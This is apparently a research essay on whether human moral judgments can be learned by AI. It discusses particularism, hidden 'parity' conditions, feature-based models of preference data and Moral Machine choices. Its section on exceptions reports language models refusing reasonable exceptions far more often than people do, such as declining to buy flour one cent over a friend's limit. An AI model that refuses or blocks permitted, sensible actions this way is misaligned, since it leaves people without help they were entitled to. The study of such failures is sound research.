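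Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends particularism with four answers to the argument. The first comes from Jay Garfield, who argues that people could learn a shared pattern only if it were short and clear, and that someone should then have been able to state it. Nobody has stated such a pattern even for games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that people can follow a pattern without being able to state it, but Tsu says they would need to explain how. Neural networks are now at least an example, since they learn to recognise things that nobody can define.

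Dancy's answer relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds. She concluded that people learn the typical properties of a concept, such as flying and having feathers, rather than a property that every instance shares. Dancy suggests that people learn "right" in the same way, and recognise an unusual right act because it has enough of the typical properties. This may save particularism, but it also makes moral terms easy to learn from averages. Testing whether an act has enough of the typical properties means comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, and each property on its own correlates with the verdict.

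A third answer, based on John Horty's work, is that people learn defaults, which are generalizations that hold unless something defeats them. Someone told that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, but withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A default that holds in most cases correlates strongly with the correct answer, but some generalizations of this kind don't describe most cases. Ravi Thakral, who compares moral principles to such generalizations, contrasts "mosquitoes have wings" with "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", which sounds true although few mosquitoes carry the virus. A moral default could likewise describe an important minority of cases and be a poor guide to the rest.

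Tsu's last answer, which draws on McDowell, is that people's responses may unite the acts a moral term covers, and that learning the term requires sharing those people's way of life. In Tsu's example, a Chinese observer sees filial piety when a grown man in colourful costume dances for his aged parents. A foreigner might watch several such performances and see what they have in common without understanding why they are pious. If this is right, the useful features are facts about human responses, and a learner needs some way to represent those responses before it can learn the term from a few examples.

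Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that moral terms apply because of how things are, so similar acts should get the same verdict unless there is a good reason to treat them differently. People who defend abortion, for example, are asked to explain why they oppose infanticide. Tsu replies that the argument depends on how we measure similarity. Jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and chemical composition, yet people call both jade, and the two might count as similar by one measure and dissimilar by another.

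For hidden parities, this second argument may be stronger than the first. If cases are similar when they agree on most of the relevant facts, a parity treats similar cases as differently as any rule could, because changing any one of those facts reverses the verdict. If morality worked like this, people would have little reason to demand consistency between similar cases. As Tsu's reply suggests, a different description of the facts could change which cases count as similar. But people defend their verdicts by citing ordinary facts, such as who was hurt and who agreed.

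### Exceptions to exceptions

Particularists often support their view with cases in which the verdict keeps reversing as new facts emerge. Jackson, Pettit and Smith begin with one in which someone breaks a promise. This seems wrong until we learn that it was necessary to save a life, and it seems wrong again when we learn that many more lives were lost as a result. Simon Kirchin gives another example. Refusing to share chocolate with a child may be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may again be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. He thinks such variations can continue indefinitely.

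Each fact always counts toward the same side, as the alibi and the lying witness do, even though the verdict keeps reversing. A learner can therefore discover the facts one at a time.

A rule with rare exceptions also correlates strongly with the same rule without them. If a fraction e of cases are exceptions, the correlation is 1 − 2e, regardless of which cases they are. With 5% exceptions it is 0.9, even if a parity function determines the exceptions.

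Exceptions to the exceptions make the plain rule more accurate, because they restore its original verdict. Killing is wrong, except in self-defence, except when the defender uses excessive force, and so on. Suppose each new exception applies to a tenth of the cases covered by the one before. The plain rule against killing is then right in a fraction

1 − 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001 + … = 1/1.1

of cases, or about 91%. The exceptions could go on forever, as some particularists suspect, and the plain rule would still have a correlation of about 0.82 with the correct verdict. No finite list would be completely accurate, but a list of the first three exceptions would be wrong in fewer than one case in 10,000.

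### A simple rule with a hidden condition

The pessimistic view is therefore most plausible if it concedes that simple rules usually work. Suppose a simple rule decides 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a hidden parity of ten facts out of 100 decides whether to reverse the rule's verdict. Let s be the verdict of the simple rule and q the value of the parity, where q is −1 if the verdict is reversed. The correct verdict is s in the ordinary cases and s × q in the hard ones. If q is equally often +1 and −1 in the hard cases, the correlation between the simple rule and the correct verdict is

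0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (average of q) = 0.9.

The simple rule therefore agrees with the correct verdict 95% of the time. Training can reach this accuracy quickly and then stall. Even a learner that knows which cases are hard can only guess in them, and gets half of them right. More examples of the same kind do not help, because a nearly correct parity does no better on average than a random guess. A training set of only hard cases would lower the measured accuracy to 50% without making the parity any easier to find.

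This is a mixed goal, and its statistical query dimension does not reflect the problem, because any two such goals agree in most cases. Feldman's finer measure does, because it can exclude the ordinary cases and count the uncorrelated parities in the hard ones.

The result depends on the same conditions as the pleasure example. If the parity involved only three of the 100 facts, the learner could test every set of three and reach full accuracy. If each relevant fact were absent in 90% of the hard cases, the learner could find the facts one by one. But moral facts may be more evenly balanced in hard cases than in ordinary life. Cases are hard partly because unusual facts occur together in them, so a modifier that is rare overall could be common among hard cases.

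Particularists usually describe a long series of exceptions with little in common, rather than a hidden parity. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated exceptions, each covering one case in 20,000. Together they cover 5% of cases, so a learner that knows only the simple rule is right 95% of the time, as it would be with the parity. But 200,000 judgments would include about ten examples of each exception, and accuracy would rise as the learner picked them up. With a hidden parity, accuracy would stay at 95% even with far more data, and improving it would require explanations, better features or a different way of learning. In either case, the remaining 5% of errors could matter a great deal once developers train another system to seek the model's approval.

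Real moral rules that contain a large parity are hard to find. One candidate is a chain of helping and hindering. Helping a murderer is wrong, hindering a murderer is right, and hindering someone who would have hindered a murderer is wrong. If every link is effective, the verdict depends on whether the number of hindrances is odd or even, and switching any link between helping and hindering reverses it. But this parity comes from cause and effect rather than from values, because what matters morally is whether the murder happens. A chain of ten links would confuse most people, and they would probably want to know whether the murder happened before judging anyone. The parity also isn't hidden, since anyone who knows the links can follow them one at a time.

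In a smaller example, keeping a promise is usually right, but keeping a promise to do something terrible is usually wrong, and breaking it is right. The right choice is roughly a parity of two facts, whether the promise is kept and whether it was to do something terrible. A learner can find this by testing pairs of facts, and most promises are innocent anyway. In the best-known puzzles about killing, most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push someone off a bridge to stop it. Philosophers disagree about which principle explains this, but their proposals typically involve a few facts, such as whether the death is a means of saving the others. Each fact makes killing harder or easier to justify, rather than doing both equally often.

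A researcher could look for larger parities by changing one fact at a time in cases that people judge confidently and models get wrong. If a parity decided these cases, changing any relevant fact would reverse the verdict, whatever the other facts were. In ordinary moral disagreements, though, when someone adds a detail to a hard case, people often reply that it makes no difference or that it makes the act slightly worse.

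## How much of human preference a few simple features predict

On both the optimistic and mixed views, a few features predict most verdicts, but the two views differ about the rest. Researchers have measured how well simple features predict ratings of chatbot answers and verdicts in moral dilemmas. Finding out what decides the remaining cases is much harder, because a hidden condition and ordinary inconsistency can produce the same prediction errors.

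### Thirty-two features of a chatbot's answer

A preference dataset records which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, measured how well a short list of readable features predicts these choices. They used seven datasets and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

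They converted each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the text, and subtracted one response's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each input using a few items from a fixed list. It reduced each difference to 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a logistic regression predicted the choices from a weighted sum of the features.

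Movva and colleagues report their results as AUC (area under the curve). If we draw at random one pair that the first response won and one that it lost, the AUC is the probability that the model rates the first response's chances higher in the pair it won. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC differs from accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model picks the preferred response. On the Community Alignment dataset, a reward model with an AUC of 0.769 had an accuracy of 68.6%.

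For comparison, they trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the same choices. The table covers the five datasets they analyse most closely. The last column gives the features' gain over 0.5 as a share of the reward model's gain.

| Dataset | 32 features | Weighted sum of all 1,536 numbers | Reward model | Features' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
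| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, a weighted sum of 32 features closes two thirds of the gap in performance between guessing and the reward model. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies a similar method to six datasets and finds that five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict. These results would be impossible if people's choices were parities of such features.

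The 67% is a share of what the reward model predicts, not of human preference. The reward model learned by gradient descent, so the remaining third is also learnable, at least for a pretrained model. Any condition that is too hard for training to learn must lie in the gap between the reward model's 0.766 and a perfect 1, but that gap also includes people's inconsistency and disagreement. A reward model with eight billion parameters generally did no better than the smaller one, which is consistent with the gap coming from hard conditions or from inconsistency and disagreement.

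Part of the missing third comes from compression, since a weighted sum of all 1,536 numbers achieves 77% of the reward model's gain. The reward model can also learn finer features, combine them and take the prompt into account. Giving the linear classifier the prompt did not consistently help, but this is weak evidence that context is unimportant. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt can only change how much a difference between them matters. A weighted sum cannot represent that unless the embedding already combines prompt and response.

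Some features help a response in one context and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots, but hurt in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability reduced a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, such as a request for an elegant outfit. A reward model might wrongly learn that people dislike the topic everywhere. Still, each reversal depends on one fact about the context, and a learner given the context can easily find it.

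What a dataset can reveal also depends on how the responses in each pair differ. If both responses in every pair are equally honest, the choices contain no evidence about whether people value honesty. Movva and colleagues therefore separate measurable preferences, the features that differ within pairs, from expressed preferences, the features that predict the choice. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content. So 32 features may be enough partly because chatbot answers to the same prompt differ in few ways. If people had a hard condition on when it is right to break a promise,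 their choices could not reveal it in a dataset whose responses never differ on it.

### Looking for interactions in HH-RLHF

The features did worst on HH-RLHF, as one would expect if those choices depended on combinations of features. Oprea and Bâra (2026) argue in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that they do. They tested ten language models, with 70 million to seven billion parameters, on the dataset's roughly 170,000 comparisons. Given only the text, the models reached AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74. Oprea and Bâra then gave them four numbers for each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84.

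Some of these features predict almost nothing by themselves. Preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72–73% of both counted as refusals. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the features work through their interactions. Their model does multiply the features by its representation of the text, but they never train a version without this step, so they can't tell how much it adds. Adding each feature alone raised the best model's AUC by 0.03, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.05, which sum to 0.16, but adding all four together raised it by only 0.10. AUC gains need not add up exactly, but the smaller combined gain fits overlap between the features better than interaction.

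A program can also compute all four numbers from the text, so the gain may only show that the text-only models had not learned to use information already in the text. Movva and colleagues' reward model reached 0.789 from text alone on a filtered version of HH-RLHF. Refusals are equally common among preferred and rejected responses, yet including them improved the predictions slightly, which is the best hint of an interaction. This could happen if people like refusals of dangerous requests and dislike refusals of harmless ones, which would be a product of only two facts, whether the request is dangerous and whether the response refuses it.

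Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, ran Movva and colleagues' method on a broader mixture of preference data that included competition maths. It picked the preferred response 60.4% of the time, against 83.5% for an ordinary reward model, so its improvement over guessing was about 31% of the reward model's. A list of 32 differences in style and content is unlikely to include whether a solution is correct. The share of preferences that simple features explain therefore depends heavily on which questions researchers include.

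Wang and colleagues also replaced the single scorer on top of a fixed language model with 20 scorers and weighted them according to the prompt. This raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.8%. The underlying model was already a trained reward model and had probably combined prompt and response in its own features. The small gain therefore suggests that little context-dependence of this kind was left to find, though there may have been more to begin with.

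### Where simplicity is an assumption

Several recent methods need fewer human judgments because they assume that preferences are simple. *LoRe* (2025) treats each person's preferences as a weighted sum of a few reward functions that everyone shares, so it only has to learn a few weights for each new user. The number of shared functions is called the rank. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) explicitly imposes a low rank, and cites earlier findings that a few hidden factors often govern how preferences vary. One of the works it cites is *LoRe*, which also assumes a low rank.

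Even a genuinely low rank would limit only how people differ, not how hard the shared functions are to learn.

Sparse models instead assume that only a few features matter. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, with at most k weights different from zero. They prove that the best achievable error after n comparisons is then proportional to

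k log(d/k) / n

instead of d/n. With 2,048 features of which 100 matter, the learner needs about a seventh as many comparisons, ignoring constants. Finding the best k features exactly would require a search through every possible set. But under suitable conditions on the data, a penalty on the total size of the weights gives a nearly optimal answer quickly. This shortcut relies on the sum, in which each relevant feature makes its own contribution. A sparse parity also depends on few inputs, but its inputs make no separate contributions for the penalty to preserve.

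The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3% when Yao and colleagues trained only the last layer of a language model, and by 0.9% when they trained the whole model. It kept 4.5% of the 2,048 weights with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. The share of weights kept depends on the amount of data and the strength of the penalty, so it does not show how many features people use.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) comes closer to testing simplicity for moral judgments. A language model proposed reasons for choosing various actions in everyday dilemmas and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, privacy and respect for tradition. The researchers then asked 450 people to choose the more ethical or understandable of two actions, 20 times each. Among the 153 who gave only choices, a model restricted to the ten dimensions predicted held-out choices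 8.1 percentage points better than one restricted to ten random directions in the same embedding.

So a few considerations that people can name carry information about moral choices. The comparison doesn't show that ten are enough, because its baseline was equally restricted. Participants in another group could also confirm or remove the model's guesses about why they had made each choice. This feedback raised accuracy by 4.5 points over a model that used the same ten dimensions without it, which supports the idea that people's reasons contain information missing from a small number of verdicts.

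### Why weighted sums fit so well

Psychologists have fitted weighted sums to human judgments since the 1950s, and a 2008 meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth pooled about five decades of this research. In a typical study, a person such as a doctor rates many cases that differ on several cues, such as test results, and a linear regression predicts the ratings from the cues. These models often fit well, but this does not mean people reach their judgments by adding up weighted cues.

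The earlier rule about harm, consent and competence doesn't add the three facts together, but when all eight combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum of them still accounts for 11/15, or 73%, of the variance in the verdict. Products of two facts account for another 20%, and the product of all three accounts for the remaining 7%.

A weighted sum can predict the parity of a few facts well if each fact is usually in the same state. When a verdict is the parity of two independent facts that each hold half the time, a weighted sum explains none of the variance. When each fact is in its usual state 90% of the time, it explains 78%. For a parity of ten such facts, it explains only about 7%. A good additive fit on everyday cases is therefore strong evidence that no large parity decides most of them, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

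A close fit from a few simple features is also consistent with a mixed goal, in which a weighted sum of those features decides most cases and a hidden parity decides the rest. If the parity decides 5% of cases, a weighted sum that gets all the others right still explains about 90% of the variance. Few studies of human judgment are precise enough to detect the remaining 10%.

### Forty million decisions about driverless cars

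The Moral Machine is an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot save everyone. It has collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. The dilemmas combine 20 kinds of character, including a girl, a female doctor and a dog, with details such as whether pedestrians are crossing legally. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used the data to model dilemmas as trade-offs along abstract moral dimensions. Its model could infer individual players' principles from a limited number of choices.

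*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared such additive models with a neural network. It used about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and tested each model on decisions left out of its training data.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All characters count equally | 57.1% | 0.616 |
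| People and animals have different weights | 63.0% | 0.702 |
| Each kind of character has its own weight | 73.2% | 0.780 |
| The same, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% | 0.826 |
| Neural network | 77.4% | 0.845 |

The best additive model in the table achieves 96% of the neural network's gain in accuracy over guessing. The network needed more than 100,000 decisions to overtake the additive model, and the interactions it found added only 1.1 points of accuracy.

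Agrawal and colleagues then examined dilemmas where the network predicted choices better than the additive model. In one, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat was crossing legally, and the car had to swerve to save the woman. The additive model predicted that 41% of players would save her, because it subtracted penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing. The network predicted 80%, and 78% of players saved her. Players mostly ignore swerving and legality when choosing between humans and animals. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the additive model six new features for the type of dilemma, such as humans against animals or old against young, its accuracy rose to 77.1%. Adding the types to the network's inputs made no difference once it had enough data, which suggests that it had already learned to distinguish them.

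The remaining errors revealed further exceptions. For example, players strongly prefer humans to animals, but this preference is much weaker when all the humans are criminals. As in a staircase function, the exception refines a rule that already predicts most choices. This is good evidence for the optimistic view of these dilemmas, although the researchers could find only exceptions that the network had already learned.

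They made that dependence into a method in a longer study of 15 million decisions. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, start from the fact that a model's squared error has two parts. If f is the true pattern, g is a simple model and y is what people chose, then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + variance of the noise.

The largest errors in a big dataset are often mostly noise, so they recommend comparing the simple model with a well-trained neural network, used as a proxy for f, instead of with the raw choices. This helps researchers find learnable exceptions. Preregistered experiments confirmed three of the effects suggested by this comparison, including the one about criminals. But if f contains a hidden parity that the network cannot learn, researchers using this method will treat the parity's effects as noise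 and look elsewhere.

Agrawal and colleagues describe a dilemma that 649 people had seen, in which over 99% of them let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. Both the additive model and the network predicted the opposite, so the researchers suspected noise and looked at similar dilemmas. Chance alone would hardly produce such a lopsided vote, and the most likely explanation is a fault in the data. But a large parity would also produce near-unanimous verdicts that a well-trained network gets wrong. Similar dilemmas could not show which explanation was right, because under a parity they often have opposite verdicts.

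### Reading the errors that remain

The network is 77.4% accurate, and some of its errors are unavoidable because people disagree and its inputs include nothing about the individual player. Agrawal and colleagues list five dilemmas of humans against animals in which between 67% and 83% of players made the majority choice. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right only 73% of the time on these, if players saw them equally often.

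Disagreement among annotators also explains some of the errors in preference data. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting the weight of this feature for each person, using 16 of their conversations, raised AUC by up to 1.1%.

| Cause of the errors | What a further test would find |
|---|---|
| A person answers inconsistently | The same person gives a different answer when asked again |
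| People disagree | Each person is consistent, but different people give different answers |
| The description omits a relevant fact | Errors fall when the model receives that fact |
| A few facts interact | Errors fall with more data, or when researchers test small sets of facts |
| A large hidden parity decides the verdict | People are consistent and agree, but more data of the same kind does not help |

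The third and fifth causes are easy to confuse, because a missing fact can also leave errors that more data does not reduce. A balanced factorial design, in which the researcher chooses some facts and shows people every combination of them equally often, can separate the two causes. All the facts and their products are then uncorrelated, so multiplying the verdict by any product and averaging the results gives that product's weight. Ten yes-or-no facts require 1,024 scenarios. If people judged by the parity of all ten, only the product of all ten would correlate with the verdict, and it would match perfectly.

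The design can reveal a parity only among facts that the researcher included. If the parity also depended on an eleventh fact that varied at random between scenarios, even the ten-fact product would average zero and the verdicts would look like noise. Larger designs soon become impractical, since 20 facts have more than a million combinations. Researchers with many facts therefore usually show only some of the combinations and assume in their analysis that products of many facts have no effect. That assumption is reasonable for most purposes, but it rules out large parities without testing for them. The Moral Machine allows products of up to 40 inputs, and Agrawal and colleagues count more than 11,000 products of three inputs.

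## How language models handle exceptions and context

If human values are a mixed goal, in which simple features decide most cases and a hard-to-learn condition decides the rest, trained models should do well on ordinary cases and badly on exceptions. Several studies have found that language models handle exceptions badly. This fits the pessimistic view, but exceptions could also be difficult because they are rare in the training data, policies are vague, developers train models to be cautious, or models miss details in the text. Each of these causes should produce a different pattern of errors.

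### One cent over the limit

A friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs $10.01. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put this case to people in the United States, and 92.3% said they would buy the flour. Language models' answers were mostly against buying it. The reason in GPT-4o's answer was that paying the extra cent would fail to respect the friend's wishes.

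The flour scenario was one of ten, each with a stated policy and six degrees of violation. Each of the 303 participants saw every scenario at one randomly chosen degree. Their answers depended heavily on the degree. Most (59.6%) would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 90.6% refused when the customer lived 15 miles outside it.

The researchers tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, including o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and pooled the results by company. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree. Google's models were the most flexible, but people still refused less often than those models in 48 of the 60 combinations.

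These errors suggest a general tendency to stick to stated rules rather than a failure to find a hidden parity. Within each scenario only one thing varies, such as the price of the flour, and people become more lenient as the violation gets smaller. A learner that was guessing at a hidden condition would also grant some exceptions that people reject, but these models nearly always erred by refusing.

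### Verdicts alone, and verdicts with reasons

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the participants' answers, using one scenario at a time. They trained some copies of each model on the yes-or-no verdicts alone, and others on both the verdicts and the participants' explanations, such as that the customer was not to blame for a torn shirt. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and the participants'.

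| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Verdicts only | 29.3 (303 answers) | 16.2 (303 answers) |
| Verdicts with explanations | 15.9 (50 answers) | 21.9 (303 answers) |

Fifty answers with explanations helped GPT-4o more than 303 verdicts without them, which is roughly what one would expect if the verdicts depended on something hard to find. But Gemini learned more from the verdicts alone, so they clearly contained a signal that training could pick up.

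Even GPT-4o's difficulty can't have come from having to find a hidden condition. Each scenario has only six versions, with about 50 human answers to each, so a table of six refusal rates would match the participants exactly. The comparison for GPT-4o is also uneven. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, so the figure for verdicts covers four scenarios and the one for explanations covers those four plus the flour scenario. Explanations may have helped simply because each answer gave the model about 18 words to learn from instead of one.

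Training on explanations for one scenario also brought the models closer to people in the other nine. The gap in those nine was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. The models probably already had some idea of which exceptions are reasonable, and training made them act on it, since a model could hardly learn the hidden condition for running a red light from examples about airline tickets. Their refusal rates also matched people's much better at the correct degrees of violation than when the researchers shuffled the degrees, so the models did not just become more lenient overall.

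### Exceptions that the model can read

In the scenarios above, the policy doesn't specify when to make an exception. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply written exceptions. It paired each of 1,000 user-chatbot conversations with three policies and asked models to list every rule the chatbot had broken.

The first policy contains only independent rules. The second adds exception rules, which waive another rule in certain circumstances, and conditional rules, which make another rule stricter. The third has the same structure but uses invented concepts that a model must learn from the policy itself. A model gets a case right only if its list is exactly correct.

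| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Where errors occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 58.1% | Mostly ordinary rules |
| Exceptions and conditions added | 28.7 | 35.3% | 30.4% | Mostly exception rules |
| Invented concepts | 33.0 | 12.9% | 13.7% | More often conditional rules |

Part of this decline comes from the length of the lists. If GPT-5.5 made independent errors and was as accurate on every rule as it was at the first level, it would get 33% of the lists exactly right with 28.7 rules instead of 16.1, which is close to its actual score. The same calculation predicts 38% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the exceptions seem to have made the task somewhat harder for it. At the third level, the calculation predicts 28% for GPT-5.5, more than twice the actual figure, so the invented concepts must have made the task harder.

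Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that these errors come from poor reading. In a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes on exception rules, the most common cause was applying an exception whose conditions the conversation did not meet. For example, one exception covered users who asked only about the ethics of a question, but the model applied it to a user who had also asked for detailed moderation criteria. Statistical query hardness cannot explain these errors, because it concerns finding a rule from labelled examples, and the models were given every rule.

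On a measure that gives credit for nearly correct lists, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high barely changed its score on independent rules, but added 5.5 points at the second level and 14.5 at the third. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant parts of the policy, its share of exactly correct lists at the second level rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. Nobody measured how well people do on the task. Other language models wrote the policies and voted on the correct answers, and human experts checked only a sample.

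*RuleWeaver* (2026), another test with written rules, also reports consistently low scores on exceptions, although it tested models with reasoning switched off where possible. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares how models judge a rule by itself and as part of a full set of rules. Depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency. The models in the flour study were too strict, but this shift goes the other way, so excessive caution can't be the only problem.

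Errors of this kind can also disappear quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven of 68 scenarios about a fictional law on spacecraft. The researchers ran each of the seven another ten times and got no correct answers. A prompt that warned the model about the problem reduced the number of wrongly rejected applicants from seven to four, but led it to accept 20 who should have failed. By April, the model of the same name was wrong in only about 1.5% of the scenarios. Simpson and colleagues work for a company developing an alternative to language models for such decisions, so they have an interest in showing these failures, but they also report the improvement.

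### Whether models shift as people do

Context can also make a verdict more or less likely without reversing it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* with Contextual MoralChoice, a dataset containing 302 base dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation mentions the further crimes that his death could prevent, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your own family.

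Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all became more likely to break the rule when the context changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift did not depend on how strictly a model followed the rules in the base dilemmas.

A large hidden parity would produce a different pattern. If the base verdicts were evenly split, changing one fact would turn half of them towards breaking the rule and half away from it, so the average shift would be zero. The details in this dataset mostly pushed verdicts in one direction, for both people and models, so each detail is correlated with the verdict and a learner can detect it. However, Sauter and Schirmer chose these kinds of detail because earlier research had shown that such details move people's judgments, so they would probably have left out a fact whose effects cancel out. They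 also changed only one detail at a time, so they did not test interactions.

For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, seeing one version of each. Their answers shifted most when the victims were family or friends (12.2 points), less with emotional details (10.5) and least with consequences (8.3). For most models, consequences caused the largest shift.

A model's agreement with people on the base dilemmas poorly predicted how closely its shifts in judgment matched theirs. GPT-4o mini had the highest agreement, at 65%, and the rank correlation between its shifts and people's was between 0.28 and 0.50, depending on the kind of detail. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the base dilemmas, but its correlation for emotional details was 0.61.

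These weak links could largely be noise. Each dilemma had four versions, so only about 33 of the 132 people answered each version. The sampling error in the human shift for a single dilemma is therefore about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that shifted exactly as the wider population does would probably correlate only modestly with this sample.

Sauter and Schirmer also describe dilemmas that contain an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. In these dilemmas, the added details changed people's answers a great deal but barely affected the models' answers. The researchers suspect that this results from training models to follow instructions, which would also explain why models refused to buy the flour.

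### What each cause predicts

The possible causes differ in how errors should respond to more data and to a clear statement of the condition.

| Cause | More verdicts on exceptional cases | Stating the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is hard to find | No improvement for a very long time | Rapid improvement |
| Exceptions are rare in the data | Steady improvement | Rapid improvement |
| The policy is vague | Improvement until the model predicts as well as people's disagreement allows | Helps if it settles what the policy means |
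| Training made the model too cautious | Rapid improvement, including on other topics | Little improvement if the model still puts the basic rule first |
| The model reads context poorly | Little improvement unless it learns to read better | Errors continue until it reasons longer or has less to read |

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) supports the first row. It proves that training on the average gradient fails to find a random parity when the model gets only the final answers, and that more examples can make the problem harder. Two different parities may agree on more than half of a small sample by chance, but this chance agreement shrinks as the sample grows. If training also supplies the intermediate steps, a Transformer can learn the parity efficiently.

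None of the studies of exceptions and context shows this pattern. Gemini improved with a few hundred verdicts, and what it learned carried over to other topics, as expected if it had originally been too cautious. Vagueness probably contributed too, since people also disagreed about the pizza delivery. In *SafePyramid*, models made errors even though the conditions were stated, and more reasoning helped, which is consistent with the models misreading those conditions.

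However, these studies could hardly have detected a hard-to-find condition. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained each model on only one number of verdicts per scenario, so their results don't show how performance changes with more verdicts. The other two studies did not train models on verdicts at all. The results therefore undermine these failures as evidence for the pessimistic view, but they don't show that the view is false. They also date quickly, since the most recent models in the three main studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may handle exceptions much better.

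### Learning curves for exceptions alone

A better test would be to train a model on more and more verdicts and plot its accuracy on the exceptional cases alone, because overall accuracy barely reflects them.

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, plotted such curves for a task like the earlier cartoon-bee one. In their task, 207 people sorted eight bugs. One feature gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions. People who saw the bugs in random order began with 44% accuracy on the exceptions, which is worse than guessing, because they applied the simple rule to them. By the end, 44.4% of this group had learned both the rule and the exceptions.

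The order of the examples made a large difference, even though all three groups saw each bug equally often. When the exceptions became more common during training, 65.3% of people learned both, and when they became less common, only 19.4% did. The three orders ranked the same way for small neural networks trained on the same sequences. A model that fails to learn exceptions from one sequence of examples might therefore learn them from another, so a single flat curve doesn't prove that the exceptions are hard to find.

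Measuring how quickly the difficulty grows with the number of interacting conditions is more informative. Suppose an exception applies only when several independent facts all hold, and each holds half the time. Each additional fact halves the number of exceptional cases, so a learner needs twice as many verdicts to see the same number of exceptions. When the verdict depends on the parity of some facts hidden among 100, training time grows 100-fold with each additional fact, according to the formula that Abbe and colleagues conjectured.

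| Interacting facts | Verdicts needed to see 50 exceptions, if all the facts must hold | Approximate training steps, if the condition is a parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 51,200 | 10¹⁸ |

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) cites several studies of neural networks in which the number of examples sufficient to learn a parity also grows steeply with its size.

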